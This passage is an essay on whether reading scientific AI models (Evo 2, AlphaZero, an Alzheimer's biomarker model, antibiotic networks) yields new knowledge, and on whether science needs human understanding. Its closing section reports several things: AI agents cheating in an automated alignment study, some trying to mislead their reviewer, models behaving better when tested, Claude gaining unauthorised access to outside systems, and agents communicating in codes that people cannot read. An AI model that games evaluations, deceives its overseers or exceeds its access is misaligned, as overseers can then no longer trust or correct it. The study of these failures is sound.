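Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and research, has also worked on Evo 2. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that researchers can recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. It would be impressive for a model to learn this from DNA alone, but biologists already had the tree, so this finding, like the earlier one about Evo 2, is a rediscovery.

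### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many standard human chess concepts can be read from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

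AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before choosing a move. The researchers compared the network's activations along its preferred continuation with those along worse ones. They then searched for candidate concepts, each a direction in the activations that used as few neurons as possible and along which the preferred continuation consistently scored at least as high as the worse ones.

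The researchers filtered the candidates in two stages. They first showed examples of each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, and kept the concept only if that version learned to solve new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

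Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to solve puzzles that each illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

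| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25 to 47 per cent. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves the black king weaker, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster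 solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four new ones after studying.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might also have improved, perhaps because they had learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they did compare the chosen examples with random positions, and the chosen examples worked better. A similar comparison for people would have made the human result much more convincing.

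The sample was also small. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, those counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

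If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they could apply them without having a clear statement of them. The researchers tried to describe the concepts but warned that their descriptions may not capture a concept's full depth. The grandmasters learned from moves, much as Go players had, but in their case the researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show them.

It is hard to call these concepts entirely new, because players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen. AlphaZero combined such ideas in unfamiliar ways. The study is best seen as extending human chess knowledge, although it has the clearest evidence that people learned something by reading a model.

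### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

In 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, the company behind the Pleiades model, reported a finding that could matter to patients. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades learned from the sequences of these fragments and from their methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then applied the model to blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study to distinguish those with Alzheimer's disease from those without it.

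Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team investigated the basis of a model's predictions. They expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. But using a sparse autoencoder, they found nine features that accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length.

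The team tested this by building a much simpler classifier that people can read. They started with 2,478 possible inputs, made up of seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, where it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This means that if one person with Alzheimer's and one without are chosen at random, there is a 78 per cent chance that the classifier gives the person with Alzheimer's the higher score.

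With only 25 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fragment-length score is wide, running from 0.56 (barely useful) to 0.95 (excellent). A classifier based on methylation alone scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the evidence that fragment length works better on new patients is still weak. Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the score to 0.84, but that gain is also uncertain.

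Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were handled. If a clinic left patients' blood standing longer than healthy volunteers' blood, cells breaking down in the tube could change the mix of fragment lengths, and a model could use that change to identify patients. The groups were well matched for age and sex, and the signal seemed to carry over to a separate study, which is some evidence against this explanation. Goodfire says the result does not rule out such artefacts or establish a biological mechanism.

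The team also found that the classifier could not detect Parkinson's disease, scoring 0.51. They suggest the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a signal that came from how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer in its promotional material. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the work the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is premature for a pilot test on 25 people. The company's detailed report more cautiously describes the work as an early proof of concept and says that tests on larger groups are under way.

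Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but the team says nobody had systematically studied it in Alzheimer's. If the result holds up, it will extend a known kind of test to another disease. Reading the model was still useful, because it pointed the team to a measurement they had not expected to matter.

### Tracing antibiotic predictions to parts of molecules

Antibiotic researchers have used a simpler method to explain a model's predictions. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard trained graph neural networks on 39,312 compounds to predict whether a compound stops bacteria and whether it harms human cells. The team then applied the networks to about 12 million other compounds and identified the chemical substructures, or parts of molecules, associated with predicted antibiotic activity.

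Suppose a model gives a molecule a 90 per cent chance of being an antibiotic. If a core of 12 atoms scores 85 per cent on its own, and the rest of the molecule scores only 5 per cent, the core is probably responsible for the prediction. Chemists can then group molecules that share a core and test a few from each group.

The team tested the highest-ranked compounds in the laboratory, with successful results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* attributes the work to F. Wong and colleagues and describes it as a search for a new structural class of antibiotics. Very few new classes have reached patients in the past 40 years, so finding one is potentially more valuable than finding another variant of an existing drug.

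This explanation concerns the model's input, and the researchers did not need to interpret the model's internal features, so it is only loosely an example of microscope AI. Chemists can learn from it which part of a molecule matters to the prediction, but not how that part harms a bacterium. To find that out, biologists would have to study what the compound does inside the cell.

### How many new mechanisms?

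None of these nine findings is a new mechanism:

| Source | Finding | Evidence from outside the model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's law of gravitation | Known physics | Rediscovery |
| *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* | Standard chess concepts | Known chess theory | Rediscovery |
| *LAMBDA* | Prophage feature in Evo 2 | Mixed results on other genomes | Rediscovery |
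| *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* | Dark-matter formula | Simulation only | Extension |
| Simon and Zou | Missing protein labels and possible binding sites | Second database supports two labels | Extension |
| *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* | Amino acids that may stabilise nanobodies | Still candidates | Extension |
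| Schut and colleagues | Unfamiliar chess concepts | Four grandmasters, no control group | Extension |
| Goodfire | Fragment lengths linked to Alzheimer's | 25 people from a separate study | Extension |
| *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* | Substructures linked to antibiotic activity | Laboratory tests | Extension |

Nine findings are too few to show that the approach cannot produce new mechanisms. If one attempt in five produced a new mechanism, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in nine. But researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the true success rate may be lower than the rate among published studies.

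The methods also favour familiar results. Simon and Zou could automatically count features that matched Swiss-Prot labels, but a feature for something unknown has no label to match. Schut and colleagues noticed a related problem with language, since any description of a new concept has to use words for old ones. They therefore taught by example, which let the grandmasters use an idea before anyone could describe it well.

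The Alzheimer's finding could still lead researchers to a new mechanism. They would first need to confirm the difference in fragment lengths in many more people, then find out which cells release the unusual fragments and why. If they showed that a particular disease process changes how those cells break up their DNA, they would have learned about the disease as well as the model.

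## Is human understanding needed if the results are reliable?

Examining trained models has given scientists few new explanations so far, so they will often have to decide whether to use results that nobody can explain. If those results keep proving right, it is fair to ask why anyone should spend resources on explaining them. Heidari and Mohseni answer this question while assuming that AI systems are more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They make this assumption, which favours AI, so that their case for human understanding will still hold as models improve.

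### Three reasons to want understanding

One reason to want human understanding is that it is valuable in itself. Few mathematicians doubt the Riemann Hypothesis, but they still want to know why it is true. That value may justify spending a career on the question, but it doesn't help a health ministry decide how much treatment to give up to learn why it works.

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that understanding lets people anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. An AI system that is accurate in one field may be inaccurate in a new one, or may not pursue the ends people want. To rule this out, people who understand the subject need to check the system in a way that doesn't rely wholly on the system itself. They warn that a society that acts on the world without understanding it can't correct its mistakes and gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on, citing a 2025 paper on gradual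 disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues.

Their remaining reason is self-government, because people can't contest a decision if nobody understands its basis. Evans and Duede observe in *After science* that humans' ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. Suppose an AI system recommends releasing a modified mosquito to end malaria in a region, and no one can explain why the plan should work. Residents could vote on it, but they would have little to argue about except the system's past record.

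Citizens already vote on power stations and vaccines that most of them couldn't explain. They can do so sensibly because some experts understand the subject and disagree in public. Self-government therefore requires that some people in the community understand the subject, but not that every voter does.

### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni turn these reasons into a test with two parts:

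- **Human understanding.** Researchers hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group can still make sense of the results without the AI's help, argue for or against them, and keep the skills this takes.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and affected communities set the goals and uses of research, while researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

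How much researchers can delegate to AI depends on which part of the work produces understanding. In a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question, understanding comes mainly from the synthesis, so AI can find and screen the studies. In ethnography, the relationship between the researcher and the participants is the method, so using an AI interviewer would change the research. AI can also do much of the checking, such as tracing every quotation to the original interview, if the researchers understand the work they are checking. But they should make the final judgement on what their results mean, because otherwise they would be relying only on the AI's interpretation.

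The second part of the test would apply even to an AI with perfect information about people's values. Heidari and Mohseni compare such an AI to one that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

The analogy is weaker for science than for elections. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and want to make those decisions more inclusive. Until that happens, the choice may be between an AI's forecast of what the public wants and a committee's guess, and the forecast could be better.

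The test also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose a team delegates 50 analyses, each of which it could understand with a week's work. Each analysis passes on its own, but understanding all of them would take almost a year, and the team would probably delegate more in the meantime. Heidari and Mohseni's labels would at least make this backlog visible. Heidari and Mohseni let each field decide how large a gap to accept between what it has verified and what it understands, but they don't say how to choose the limit.

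### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) says that people take on this kind of debt when they use an answer before they can explain it. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but scientists didn't explain how it works until 1995. Such a debt is often worth taking on, because people benefit early and researchers learn where an explanation is missing. Zittrain worries that machine learning is spreading this practice from drug discovery to many other fields at once.

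One danger is that an unexplained system can fail on unusual inputs. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people could see no difference, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. No one could have predicted this from the classifier's usual accuracy, because such a picture would almost never occur by chance.

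Results that work well separately may also interact badly. Ten drugs can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form 1,048,555, far too many to test. A pharmacologist who knows that the same enzyme breaks down two drugs can predict a problem without testing every combination. When nobody knows how the drugs work, doctors tend to discover the interactions after patients fall ill. Zittrain expects machine learning to create the same problem outside medicine, as AI systems increasingly take in data that other AI systems have produced.

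He illustrates this with an incident from 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. One seller kept its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, and the competitor kept its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's, so each round of changes raised the prices by about 26.8%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

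This example supports only part of Zittrain's argument. Both rules were easy to understand, but the result was absurd because nobody had considered them together. Explaining each system separately would not prevent such failures. But because the rules were simple, Eisen could work out what had gone wrong from a few days of prices, and either seller could have fixed it by setting a maximum price. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might not have found a rule to correct.

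Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that would record where people rely on unexplained answers. Once a hidden dataset or algorithm reached a certain level of public use, its owner would deposit a copy that academics could examine. This would cover commercial products, unlike Heidari and Mohseni's rules for papers. He thinks a theory matters much more when an AI makes predictions about someone's health than when it writes a pizza recipe, which people can enjoy without knowing why it tastes good.

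AI agents might help reduce the debt by explaining other systems. *AI for Science* (2026) accepts this possibility but warns of a new "agentic debt", which builds up when people delegate work without clear boundaries. A company could learn how its model works but still not know who authorised an agent to change it.

### Treatments that work before anyone can explain them

The most familiar argument against insisting on understanding comes from medicine, where doctors used anaesthesia, lithium and X-rays before anyone understood how they worked. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and *Starting at Go* notes that they had a spectacular effect on medicine long before physicists could explain them with quantum mechanics.

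Heidari and Mohseni agree that doctors may use a treatment that works in clinical trials while researchers look for the mechanism. The disagreement is about how much to spend on explanations afterwards, and whether research itself may skip understanding. Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining a treatment that already works takes money away from finding a new one.

An explanation of how a drug works is worth waiting for if it is expected to prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. Suppose a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, and researchers would need one year to explain how it works. There is a 2 per cent chance that the drug has a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people unless the explanation revealed it. Waiting would lead to 5,000 deaths, while using the drug immediately would lead to an average of 0.02 × 20,000, or 400, so doctors should use it immediately.

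If the fault could kill a million people before anyone stopped it, using the drug immediately would kill 20,000 people on average, and waiting would be better. So understanding in advance matters most when a failure would be very large or hard to stop. Most drugs are not like this, because trials catch many faults and doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful.

Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception for emergencies, when researchers could leave both investigation and interpretation to AI. They require a democratic decision first, but an emergency may leave little time for one. They also say that human direction would continue during the emergency, although their test for it normally includes directing how findings are interpreted. The best way to reconcile these claims is probably to assume that AI would interpret the data and people would decide what to do about it.

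They also don't define how exceptional the stakes must be. A disease that kills many thousands of people every year could qualify indefinitely, and the exception would then become normal practice. An expiry date would reduce this risk by requiring a new decision to continue the exception.

### Is a record of reliability enough?

Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that most philosophers who study this dependence think it requires trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. An opaque AI system is a problem for this view because there may be nobody who understands everything the system has learned and could answer for it.

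Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists who rely on such a system need evidence that it is reliable, but do not need to trust it as they would a colleague. His example is AlphaFold 2. He requires that researchers have established the system's reliability by experiment for the context in question, and that those researchers be trustworthy.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that scientists can trust AI-based research without full transparency, because conclusions drawn from evidence always carry some risk of error, even when only people are involved. *From understanding to justifying* describes a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm consistently produces scientifically valid results. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) concludes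 that AlphaFold's predictions count as scientific knowledge despite their opacity.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but say that understanding is a separate aim of science. That won't persuade someone who values science only for its results. *Scientific slop* argues that scientists showed what they valued when they widely adopted AlphaFold without asking whether predicting protein structures should remain a human task. However, a biologist can use a prediction and still want an explanation. *Starting at Go* praises AlphaFold but reports that many scientists find it somewhat disquieting that it hasn't given them general principles.

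A better reply starts from Ortmann's requirement that researchers establish reliability for a particular context. Suppose they test a system on 1,000 cases. It is right in 99 per cent of the 950 familiar cases and 60 per cent of the 50 unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is about 97 per cent. But a scientist who works only on unfamiliar cases will get wrong answers 40 per cent of the time. To discover this, someone has to know enough about the subject to separate the two groups.

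This is hardest at the frontier of research. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out that people are most likely to miss an AI's errors where their background knowledge is weakest. Ortmann's view therefore still requires people to understand the subject and the tests, though not every result. That is less understanding than Heidari and Mohseni ask for, and it would take much less effort to maintain.

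### Could AI systems do the understanding?

Scientists have always given up some understanding of the tools and results they rely on. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people usually kept that knowledge, whereas AI can take over both the work and the checking. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) disputes a related claim by Paul Humphreys that machine learning pushes human scientists out of the research process.

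"Usually" is an important qualification. In Thurston's account, understanding of foliations declined badly for reasons unrelated to AI, and mathematics as a whole carried on. Science can evidently survive some losses of understanding. Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask whether a practice increases or reduces it, but knowing the direction of change isn't enough to determine when a loss becomes dangerous.

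A more radical objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so their understanding would count as part of the community's. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Mario Krenn's group found this idea easier to discuss after reading Henk de Regt, because de Regt's criteria for understanding are not specific to humans. Suppose one AI system explains a proof to another, which finds a gap and helps repair it. If both can then apply the proof's idea to new problems, it would be hard to deny that they understand it in de Regt's sense.

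Heidari and Mohseni note that current AI systems can't answer for their claims as scientists do, but say that communities could come to count AI systems as members. Their main reply is that science serves human ends, and understanding helps people pursue those ends only if people have it. This partly depends on how they define the aim of science. Someone who thinks science aims at understanding of any kind could accept everything else they say and still be satisfied with the two AI systems.

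In practice, the two systems might share a mistake that no person could detect. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this risk matters less if people can verify that AI systems are reliable and pursue human ends. The case for human understanding would then rest on its value in itself and its role in self-government.

### Would explanations slow discovery?

Shalyt and colleagues want AI to produce theories as well as predictions, but they raise an objection to their own position. Some AI discoveries might use new kinds of mathematics that AI agents could communicate to one another but not explain to people. Waiting for people to understand these discoveries would then only slow progress. In earlier experiments, cooperating agents drifted from ordinary language towards their own codes, and some language models now do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Asimov Press' *The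 Legibility Problem* describes the same risk, that AI systems will express knowledge in concepts that don't correspond to human ones.

Shalyt and colleagues reply that physics would still need explicit theories that someone could prove wrong. But if AI agents could state and test such a theory themselves, the theory would meet that requirement even if no person could read it.

They make a better argument elsewhere, which is that AI systems might make more discoveries by looking for simple theories. Major advances in physics have often begun when data were scarce or scientists had misinterpreted them. In such cases, a system that needs huge amounts of data is at a disadvantage, while a simple principle can suggest what to measure next. People would probably find simple theories easier to understand too, although what is simple for an AI may not be simple for a person.

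The objection about speed is also weaker if scientists can use a result before they understand it. AI systems could keep building on the Riemann proof while mathematicians worked out its ideas. Explanations delay discovery mainly when a rule requires them first, as Tao's rule for publication does, or when they take money and people away from new research.

### AI research on AI

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a harder case. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, whereas a protein's shape doesn't depend on whether someone is testing AlphaFold. Each new model also differs from earlier ones, so their good record is limited evidence that it is safe. If people can't follow the research meant to make the next system safe, they can't independently confirm that the research has worked. Jeannot fears that people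 will gradually lose the ability to evaluate and correct AI systems if institutions train fewer scientists.

AI systems already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

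The agents' score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model's score on a test rises from 40 to 85 out of 100, the method has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean. For example, closing 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three tests gives the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43 per cent. If a method makes no progress on one test, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

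According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Their leading methods also improved results on an unseen test for all ten behaviours. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they couldn't test and revise it. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whose lead may have been partly luck. Claude's best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's announcement gives a larger difference, with Claude closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers.

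These results come from Anthropic's study of its own model, but the researchers have released their code so that others can repeat the work.

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the agents' work readable. Before seeing any results, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. Another copy of Claude rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper's description. Many of the methods were also familiar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent used a variation of one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

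If reading one paper and its code took an hour, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need almost 11 months to read all 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore used Claude to look for cheating as well, and it found 39 cases. Most were attempts to resubmit the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning. It warns that they may not appear there in future models.

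Another case from Anthropic shows that an AI search can miss important evidence. The company wanted to find cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. It had roughly 141,000 transcripts to search, so it relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts only later, while gathering files for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

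Good test results may also fail to carry over to a more important model. In an earlier experiment, nine copies of Claude beat a human team at using a weak model to train a stronger one, but The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in a production model. In a more encouraging trial from the newer study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. However, the researchers measured Sonnet's success with the same simulated conversations in which it was trying to raise its score, whereas the main study had kept those conversations as a separate test.

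Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. The tests so far don't show that this would be safe, because they cover known, measurable failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or very rare failure may have no test. They also cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated research becomes dangerous when people have to judge it themselves and can't see its mistakes.

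The study fits the human direction part of Heidari and Mohseni's test fairly well, because people chose the behaviours and set the rules. We don't know whether it passes the human understanding part, because nobody tested whether people could explain why the winning methods worked or predict where they would fail. Human understanding would provide a check that doesn't depend on the same AI, though it wouldn't guarantee safety, because people can understand a method and still overlook a fault. Outside researchers wouldn't need to study all 1,601 methods. They could take the few that a company planned to use in a released model, predict when each should fail, and test those predictions.
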